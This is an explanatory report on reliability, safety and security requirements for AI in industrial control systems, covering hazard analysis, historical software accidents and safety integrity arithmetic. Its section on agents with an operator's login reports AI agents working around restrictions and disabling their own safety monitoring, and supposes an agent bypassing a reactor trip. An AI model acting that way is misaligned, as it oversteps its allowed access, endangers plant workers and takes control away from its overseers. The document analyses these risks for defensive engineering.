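# Software reliability and security requirements for AI in safety-critical control systems

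## Control systems, and what AI does in them

A control system is a set of sensors, computers and machines that keeps a physical process within chosen limits. Such systems balance power grids, add chlorine to drinking water, keep airliners level and run chemical plants. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this work operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. Safety-critical control systems, which range from lift brakes to nuclear command, are those whose failure could injure people or seriously damage property or the environment.

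For most of their history, these systems followed rules written by engineers. Some now also contain learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Much of the vocabulary for deciding whether such a system is fit for use predates the learned components.

### Once round the loop

In a chemical reactor, a liquid reacts and gives off heat, and a valve in the feed pipe controls how fast the liquid enters. The basic control arrangement is much the same in every industry, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property, in this case the flow in the pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, which is the value the operator wants, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction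 to an actuator (a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker), which acts on the process. The flow changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The operator mostly stays outside the loop, watching it on a screen, changing set points and taking over by hand if necessary.

Loops can also be nested. A slower loop that monitors the reactor's temperature can supply the set point for the faster loop that controls the flow. This gives engineers a convenient place to put AI, since a neural network can take over the outer loop while the inner one stays the same.

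The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or motors. A supervisory system oversees the controllers. On a single site, this is usually a distributed control system, which coordinates them. For pipelines, railways and grids, where the equipment is spread over a region, it is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which may collect data from each remote site only once every five seconds, or once every sixty.

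Dangerous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers call each such action against a specific danger a safety function, and the shutdown itself a trip. Designers traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in the controls could not disable it. Some modern products let the two exchange data, which gives operators more information but reduces the isolation between the systems.

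### Where the AI sits

The Purdue model, the usual way to map these systems, sorts a plant's equipment into levels from the machinery up to the business offices. The examples below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the US.

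| Purdue level | What is there | An example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model in the controller spots local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
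| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of plant data | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and AI agents streamline business processes |

In most of these rows the AI reads data and a person decides what to do about it, but industry has already gone further. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of process control equipment, announced that several coordinated AI agents directly and autonomously control acid gas removal, a step in cleaning natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This is the company's own account of its product, but it does establish that closed-loop control by a learned component is in use outside the laboratory. Such control is also moving into standard products. Yokogawa's announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) gave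 19 November 2026 as the first day of sale for a version of CENTUM, the company's plant control system, with built-in AI functions and support for "AI control".

CISA distinguishes between different kinds of AI. A predictive model learns from past data to turn measurements into an estimate or a classification, such as that a bearing will probably fail within a month or that a vibration is abnormal. A large language model produces text in response to a request in ordinary language. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and its output can be fluent but false. This is why the agencies would almost certainly keep such models away from safety decisions. An AI agent is software that uses models to make decisions and then acts on them without waiting for a person. Many agents contain a language model, but not all do. The agents at Fadhili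 use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward.

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This division is customary rather than technically required.

### Reliable, safe and secure

These three words overlap in everyday speech, but in control engineering they name separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to write down a minimum consensus on the terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define reliability as continuity of correct service, meaning that the system keeps working, and availability as readiness for service. A pump controller that crashes for one second in every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, but it is not reliable.

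Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety from the two main international standards bodies, uses a less absolute definition. It follows IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, in defining safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Some risk therefore always remains, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly.

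Security is the ability to withstand an attacker. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the system's information), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (authorized users can use the system). A plant may run for years without a breakdown or an injury and still be insecure if anyone who gains access to its network can change its shutdown threshold.

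Improving one of these properties can weaken another. Suppose a plant trips at the slightest rise in pressure, several times a week. The plant is safe because nobody gets hurt, but it is unreliable and makes very little product. If the engineers raise the threshold, output recovers but the margin before an accident shrinks. Avižienis and colleagues identify availability and safety as a pair of properties that require such trade-offs.

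The trade-off between safety and reliability exists only where stopping is safe. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot shut down as a reactor can, so the safety of its flight controls depends mostly on their reliability. Security measures can also conflict with safety. Locking a computer after three wrong passwords works well in an office, but on an operator's console it could lock out the one person able to stop a runaway process. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

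### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as code that treats a Celsius reading as Fahrenheit. An error is the wrong value that results inside the system, in this case a temperature in the controller's memory that is far too low. A failure occurs when the system's output departs from correct service, as when the controller then shuts off the cooling to a hot vessel that needs it.

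A fault can lie dormant for years until an unusual input activates it. Many errors never become failures, for example when a new reading overwrites the bad value in time. The chain also continues upward through a plant, since a sensor failure is a fault for the controller, and a controller failure is a fault in the plant.

Correct service here means fulfilling the system's purpose. Software that matches its written specification still fails if the specification describes the wrong behaviour. This is important for learned components because nobody writes down what a neural network should do for each input. The training data replace that description, and ISO/IEC warns that a model will be wrong where the data leave out important cases. A gap in the data is a fault in much the same sense as a mistake in the code, but reviewers cannot find it by reading the program.

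Failures also differ in origin. Random failures occur as hardware wears out, for example when a bearing seizes or a circuit board cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can measure how often parts of that type do. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Under IEC 61508, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or a similar factor can remove it.

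Code does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. They can still look random, because many of the faults left in a large program are triggered by rare combinations of inputs and internal state that engineers may be unable to reproduce.

A second pump is good protection against wear because two identical pumps rarely break in the same hour. Two copies of the same program contain the same fault, so they fail together when given the same input. Avižienis and colleagues hold that protecting against reproducible design faults requires a backup with a separate design that does the same job in a different way. The same argument applies to neural networks. A second copy of a trained network guards against a broken processor, but not against errors in what the network has learned.

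### How control software differs from office software

Most experience with AI comes from ordinary commercial software, which runs under less demanding conditions than control systems do. NIST compares office systems with control systems, and five of the differences it describes are relevant to AI.

Even a momentary outage in a control system may be unacceptable, because it can kill people, destroy equipment and damage the surrounding environment. An outage in a business system mainly causes delay.

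Many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners plan any stop days or weeks ahead. Restarting is a standard fix for an office computer, but a component that needs an occasional reboot is unsuitable for these processes unless a redundant one can take over.

Control systems also have stricter deadlines than office systems, which move more data but can tolerate delays. In a control system, a correct answer that arrives late may be as bad as a wrong one. CISA cautions that AI may miss these deadlines, which matters most where the AI takes an active part in control. A model that needs two seconds to respond can advise on maintenance but cannot steady a turbine that needs a correction every few milliseconds.

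Control equipment also stays in service longer than office equipment, typically 10 to 15 years or more compared with three to five. A controller installed today may still be running around 2040, possibly on an operating system its vendor no longer supports and with too little memory for anything engineers want to add.

Updating software in a plant takes longer than in an office, where updates can be installed overnight, often automatically. The vendor tests the update, the plant owner tests it again, and the change waits for a planned outage, after which the system may need fresh validation. Learned components are hard to maintain this way because they lose accuracy as the plant drifts away from the conditions in their training data. They are usually retrained to correct this, but each retrained version is new software and must go through the whole procedure again.

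NIST's comparison dates from September 2023. In January 2026, NIST began the next revision of the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, which proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning.

### Three ways AI can touch a safety function

How much must be proved about a learned component depends on how it relates to the safety functions. ISO/IEC covers three arrangements.

AI can work inside the safety function. For example, a camera and a neural network might monitor the area around an industrial robot and stop the arm when a person steps in. If the network misses the person, the protection has failed, so the network has to meet the integrity level (a grade of required reliability) assigned to the function. This use of AI is the hardest to justify. ISO/IEC points out that a model is easier to reconcile with safety requirements when it is based on a known scientific relationship,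 but that people often use AI because no such relationship is available.

AI can also run the equipment while a conventional safety function protects against dangerous failures. The network can then make mistakes, even frequent ones, without causing harm, as long as the safety function works and nothing can disable both at once. Most of the evidence for safety must then concern the safety function, which is simple enough for engineers to analyse by established methods.

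AI can also be a tool for building the safety function, for example when a language model drafts the PLC code for a shutdown or proposes test cases for it. The AI doesn't run while the plant operates, but its mistakes may remain in the safety function. Avižienis and colleagues listed faulty tools as a source of development faults before such tools could write code on request.

### A reactor with a neural network

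The reactor's feed valve is a good test case for AI under a conventional guard. Faster feed produces more product but also more heat, which raises the pressure. A neural network reads the temperature, pressure and flow and sets the feed rate to maximise output within the vessel's limits. An ordinary PLC then moves the valve until the flow matches that rate. The engineers trained the network beforehand and froze it, so it does not learn in service. Continued learning would make its behaviour differ from that of the version they tested, a problem that ISO/IEC also raises.

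Two protections that contain no AI back up the network. One is a high-pressure trip with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve in the feed pipe. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the trip closes that valve, whatever feed rate the network has set. The other is a spring-loaded relief valve on the vessel. If the pressure climbs higher still, this valve opens and vents the contents to a collection tank, without electricity or software. The reactor needs both because the liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed is shut off.

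With this layout, the network can command far too much feed and the plant loses only an afternoon's production. But if the network drives the pressure to the limit every week, the trip has to work every week.

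## Finding the hazards: how control software and AI fail

Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangerous behaviour before it happens in the plant, for example that a network can push the reactor to its pressure limit every week. A hazard is a condition of the whole system, such as a vessel above its pressure limit, that can injure people or damage property when circumstances are bad enough. Analysts can look for hazards by asking how each part might break or when each command would be dangerous.

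### How each part might break

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists a system's parts and the ways each can fail, then traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Engineers have used such methods since the 1940s, in military technology and on the Apollo programme, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI.

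For the reactor, one row of the analysis would cover the feed valve, which can stick open. Liquid then keeps flowing and the pressure rises until the trip closes a separate valve. Another row would cover the temperature sensor, which can read too low and cause the network to increase the feed. The analyst can put a measured failure rate beside most rows and see which parts need a backup.

The row for the neural network is harder to fill in. "Commands too much feed" is easy to write, but the network's failures are systematic, so there is no failure rate to look up and no obvious list of causes.

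Some accidents happen without any part breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not include it, and the engines stopped while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

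FMEA tends to miss such cases because it examines parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the parts behave the same together as they do alone, with no feedback loops between them. That was roughly true of older electromechanical equipment, but a modern control system consists largely of feedback loops.

### When a command is unsafe

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems of this kind. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, here deaths and injuries from a burst vessel, and the hazard that could cause them, pressure above the vessel's limit. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The operator sets limits for the network, the network sends a feed rate to the PLC, the PLC moves the valve, and measurements travel the other way.

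Next, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. It might be absent when the process needs it, or present when it should not be. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If it lasts for a while, it might stop too soon or go on too long. Leveson and Thomas hold that these categories cover every possible unsafe command, and they are general enough to fit an aircraft's brakes or a false missile warning. For the reactor's feed command, the answers might look like this:

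| The command is | Example on the reactor | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The temperature climbs and the network sends no lower feed rate | Send a lower rate whenever the temperature passes a set value |
| Wrongly given | The network commands a high rate while the vessel is too cold for the liquid to react, so liquid builds up and later reacts all at once | Keep the feed at a minimum below the reaction temperature |
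| Mistimed | The network raises the feed before the cooling water is flowing | Wait for a confirmed cooling flow |
| Stopped too soon | The network cuts the feed after a pressure rise, then restores it before the liquid in the vessel has reacted | Keep the feed low until the pressure has been steady for a set time |
| Held too long | The network keeps a high rate after the cooling water starts to fail | Cut the feed within a set number of seconds |

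Every example names the real state of the vessel, which may differ from what the network's data show. In the next step, the analyst asks how each unsafe command could arise. A command could be absent, for example, because the computer running the network has crashed. The PLC, working as designed, then holds the valve at the last rate it received. An FMEA would list the crash and the PLC in separate rows, and each could look harmless. In STPA, the analyst considers them together and derives a new requirement that the PLC must drop to a low feed rate if no fresh command arrives within, say, two seconds.

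The high-pressure trip would catch most of the mistakes in the table, but the analyst keeps them all because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the trip also fails.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found everything that older methods such as FMEA found, and more, at much lower cost. They are judging their own method and refer readers mainly to workshops at MIT for the evidence, so the claim about cost in particular deserves some caution. The claim that STPA finds more is easier to accept for software, since STPA covers commands that FMEA has no row for. But STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen, and a plant owner still needs to know how often the shut-off valve sticks, so it makes sense to use both.

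Learned components make the "why" step harder because the cause may lie in the training. *RL-STPA* (2026) reworks the steps for controllers that use reinforcement learning. For the reactor, an analyst would have to check whether the training data included cold starts and the reward penalised a build-up of unreacted liquid.

### Two coding errors

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents, some of them fatal, in which it gave massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with a low-intensity electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much more intense beam. Feitelson's lecture slides on the case attribute the overdoses to race conditions in the code that read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the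 result depends on the timing of processes that run at the same time. An operator who corrected an entry quickly enough could leave the machine with mismatched settings.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but its hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when the settings are wrong, limited the consequences. The Therac-25 had no such interlocks, and its designers relied on the computer alone, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) describes. Fixing the bugs one by one did not make the machine safe, and Leveson and Turner concluded that complex software will always contain another bug. Protection has to come from something that doesn't share the software's faults. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. The reactor's trip may have this weakness if its logic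 runs on a PLC, but the spring-loaded relief valve does not.

Another race condition contributed to the Northeast blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off electricity to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, used alarm software in which two processes could write to the same data at once. When they did so that afternoon, the alarm program went into an endless loop. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the window in which this could happen lasted milliseconds. The software had run for more than three million hours at various utilities without showing the bug, and engineers needed about eight weeks to find it.

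The last valid alarm came in at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. The server running the alarms failed at 14:41. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and confirmed that its programs were running, but the alarms were still frozen, and control room operators did not tell the computer staff until 15:42. By then, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and disconnected, each loss pushing more power onto the remaining lines.

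Other companies phoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own screens showed nothing wrong. With the alarm system down, they saw no alarms, just as they would have if the grid were running normally. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force pointed out that FirstEnergy could have set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm system, but had not. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitoring program sends every few seconds. If the signal stops, a warning goes off. The heartbeat should come from the part of the program that processes the alarms, since a check that the server was running would have passed at 15:08.

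### Two systems that followed their specifications

Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as an omitted situation, rather than from coding errors like these.

Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of a requirement carried over from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the routine grew past 32,767, the largest value the program could convert to its 16-bit format, and the conversion failed.

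The specification required the guidance unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. Shutting down is reasonable when a chip breaks, because a healthy backup can take over. Here the backup was running identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer received diagnostic data from the failed unit, processed them as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

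Engineers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

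The guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, within its operating domain, the range of conditions for which engineers had designed and tested it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board warned against treating that record as proof that the software would work on Ariane 5. Similarly, if a neural network has run one reactor well for five years, that does not prove it will work on a larger one.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave a falsely high reading of this angle, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down.

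The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, identified several flaws in the design. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Five seconds after the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the pushes could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

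Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without the sensor fault that would cause the movement in a real flight. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, that fault also shook the captain's control column, as in an approaching stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to work out several apparent problems at once.

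On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could cope. A near miss can mean that the safeguards work or that the crew was lucky, and one flight is too few to tell which. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches four months later, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. When electric power returned to the stabiliser, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

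Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the crash, so the software was only part of the cause. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that MCAS also failed to meet some of Boeing's own design requirements. But MCAS was designed to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing has since changed it so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose.

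### What learned components add

A learned component can suffer from all of these problems, because it runs on ordinary computers and is surrounded by ordinary code. Training introduces others. Attackers can provoke some of them, but they also occur without an attack.

The best-documented AI failure is confident error outside the operating domain. A neural network calculates an output for any input, even an unfamiliar one. Its confidence score comes from the same learned patterns as its answer, so the score can stay high when the answer is wrong. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 for any pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 90% of video frames. It was 99% reliable in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 harder ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it failed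 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. In one of these failures, low sun dazzled the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames.

The researchers chose the harder scenarios to probe known weaknesses, and the detector was several years old, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often cars on the road would fail. The finding that applies to other systems is that the network itself gave no warning when it failed. Such failures have to be detected from outside the network, by checking its output against something else that engineers know. For example, a person who was on the pavement a moment ago cannot vanish, and a separate monitor that checked for this kind of inconsistency caught 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the detector labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. Networks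 also raise false alarms, which CISA warns can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns.

Drift happens more slowly. Scale builds up on the reactor's cooling coils, for example, and after a few months the same feed rate produces a hotter vessel than it did in the training data. No single reading looks wrong, but engineers can spot drift by comparing expected and measured temperatures at each feed rate and watching for a gap that widens week after week.

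A shortcut is a pattern that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the reactor's operators always turned up the cooling pump before a hot batch. The network may learn to treat pump speed as the sign of a hot batch and largely ignore the temperature. It would then do well in tests on data from the same period but misjudge the heat after maintenance staff install a pump that runs at a different speed. Engineers can look for shortcuts by changing an input that should not matter and seeing whether the output changes, or by testing on data from another plant.

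In reinforcement learning, hazards often start with the objective. If the reactor network is rewarded for output and not penalized for using the trip, running right up to the limit is a good strategy, and it leads to the weekly trips. The network is working properly by the only standard it was given, much as the Ariane guidance unit was. Its score keeps improving, so engineers have to look for the problem in quantities that the score leaves out, such as the number of trips, wear on the valve, or how close the pressure comes to its limit on an average day.

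Language models also fabricate data, because they generate text that is likely to follow from what came before and can produce a plausible temperature reading as easily as a real one. If a model summarises the night shift and one reading is missing from the log, it may supply a number. The number will probably look normal, which makes it more dangerous than an obvious gap. The practical check is to trace every figure back to the plant's archive and reject any without a matching record.

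Most language models generate text with some randomness, so two operators who describe the same alarm may get different advice, and a procedure that is right in one test may be wrong in the next. This inconsistency shows up only when someone repeats the question, so a single successful trial proves little. The reactor's frozen network does not have this problem if it runs without randomness.

Some failures appear only when automatic systems interact. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought a ferry system in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did on a moving ferry. Both the cars and the ferries were working as intended. Learned controllers make such interactions harder to foresee because nobody has written down how each will respond to the other.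 If one network runs the reactor and another saves energy on the cooling water, a cut in cooling could lead the first network to cut the feed, which would then make less cooling look sufficient. When the first network next raised the feed, the reactor would have less cooling than it had in training. Typical signs of such interactions are measurements that swing back and forth in step, or several controllers changing their outputs within seconds of each other.

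### Agents with an operator's login

AI agents add the risk that software will take actions nobody asked for. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

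An agent with an operator's login can send every command the operator can, so a hazard analysis has to cover all of those commands, even those the agent's task doesn't require. On the reactor, these might include changing the network's limits, silencing an alarm or bypassing the trip for maintenance. If the agent's task is to restore production after a shutdown, the trip is an obstacle, and an instruction to leave it alone may not be enough, because agents have already worked around restrictions of this kind. The analyst should assume that the agent will at some point send any command its login allows.

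*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and includes a relevant constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is hard to meet because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent with a more capable one without changing the login. If a plant accepts the new model without repeating the analysis, it is relying on the old model's record.

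## Setting the required reliability

How reliable the reactor's trip must be depends on how often people will accept a burst vessel, how often the pressure reaches the trip's limit, and what else would prevent a burst if the trip did nothing. The reactor's owner therefore cannot set the required reliability from a list of hazards alone.

### From an accident rate to a target

Someone has to choose the tolerable accident rate, because it cannot be calculated. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants, leaves the choice to national law and to the application. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), an identical national edition of the standard, records the principle, which many countries accept, that owners should keep adding protection until its cost becomes disproportionate to the risk it removes.

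Suppose the reactor's owner settles on 2 × 10⁻⁶ burst vessels a year, or one in 500,000 years. No reactor lasts that long, but a thousand such reactors would have one burst about every 500 years.

Engineers call each occasion when the process needs a safety function a demand. The chance that the function does not work when needed is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The vessel bursts only if the pressure reaches the trip's limit, the trip fails, and the relief valve fails too. If these failures are independent, the accident frequency is the demand frequency multiplied by both PFDs. Turned round, this gives the target for the trip:

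required PFD = tolerable accident frequency / (demand frequency × PFD of the other independent layers)

With conventional controls, the pressure might reach the limit once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If the relief valve has a PFD of 10⁻², the trip needs a PFD of 2 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻³, which allows it to fail on one demand in 500.

IEC 61508 sorts reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the bands for probability of failure per demand, and IEC 61511 gives both these and the bands for failures per hour.

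| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's trip falls in SIL 2. Suppose the owner then installs the neural network, and its mistakes raise the demands on the trip to 0.5 a year. The same formula gives a maximum probability of failure on demand of 2 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.5 × 10⁻²), or 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. The trip must now be five times as reliable, even though it has not changed and the network is outside the safety function.

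The per-hour column is for functions that work continuously or face more than about one demand a year. It would apply if the network drove the pressure to the limit every week, because a broken trip would face a demand within days. An accident would follow almost every time the trip broke and the relief valve also failed. The trip could have at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 3.

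All of this arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the reacting liquid leaves a crust that can block both the relief valve and the pipe to the trip's pressure sensor. If both are blocked on one demand in 10,000, the original 0.1 demands a year produce 10⁻⁵ accidents a year from this cause alone, five times the tolerable rate. Better electronics in the trip would not reduce this rate. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of such common causes and uses plugging as its example.

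### What it takes to reach SIL 3

Much of a PFD comes from parts that have broken without anyone noticing. If the trip's shut-off valve sticks once in 250 years on average and staff test it once a year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months. The valve therefore contributes half a year divided by 250 years, or 0.002, to the PFD, which is the trip's whole SIL 2 target. Testing it five times a year would lower its contribution to 0.0004, but that is the whole SIL 3 target, with no allowance for failures in the sensor and the logic.

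A SIL also requires more than a low enough PFD. ABB, a maker of control equipment, lists two further conditions from IEC 61508: the architecture must tolerate enough hardware faults, and the equipment must have the right systematic capability, meaning its makers took enough care to prevent systematic failures. Frequent testing finds stuck valves, but repeating a test the software has already passed will not reveal faults in cases the test doesn't cover.

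Instead of relying on a single SIL 3 system, the owner could add protection, since IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together to provide the risk reduction of SIL 3. Alternatively, the engineers could retrain the network to stay further from the limit, which may be cheaper than either option. The standard similarly tells owners to avoid single SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain, and to consider a safer process or more layers of protection.

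### Why an ordinary controller earns little credit

IEC 61511 lets the owner take very little credit in the calculation for accidents the network prevents, for instance by cutting the feed when a cooling pump stops. Under the 2003 text, the owner may claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for a controller that was not built to the standard. SIL 1 begins just above that factor, so a larger claim would amount to claiming a SIL without doing the work the standard requires for one.

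A more basic reason for the limit is that the controller may have caused the dangerous event. If the network has misread the vessel's temperature and commanded too much feed, nobody can count on the same network to notice and correct the mistake.

A related rule on demand frequency bars an owner from assuming that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. This is close to the 0.1 in the reactor example, and no test result for the network would justify a much smaller number. The rule sets no upper limit, so a network that causes 0.5 demands a year has to enter the calculation at 0.5. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, discusses in its podcast how the current edition of IEC 61511 (2016, amended 2017) also restricts both claims.

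### Aircraft: from one in a million to one in a billion

Civil aviation instead divides its tolerable accident rate among the failures that could be catastrophic. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from failures of aircraft systems, which gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share. Each condition is therefore allowed a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current US guidance on meeting such targets, though manufacturers may propose other methods.

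The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight control, regardless of cause. For software, developers follow a separate document, DO-178C, published in 2011. Safety engineers assign each program a level according to the worst effect a malfunction could have, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The totals below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

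| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At level D, developers must write down what the software should do, show that this agrees with the needs of the aircraft system, and test the program against it. Level C adds the design and detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. These additions account for much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62.

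Developers must also maintain traceability, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that meets no requirement. The alignment routine behind the first Ariane 5 failure, for example, traced back to a requirement of Ariane 4.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

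Suppose the reactor's trip closes the valve when the pressure is high and the bypass is off, or when someone presses the emergency button. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. The engineers first try high and then normal pressure with the bypass off and the button untouched. They then return to high pressure and switch the bypass on, which should keep the valve open. Finally, they press the button, which should close it. The number of tests avoided grows with the number of conditions. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives an example with six conditions and 64 combinations that needs only seven tests.

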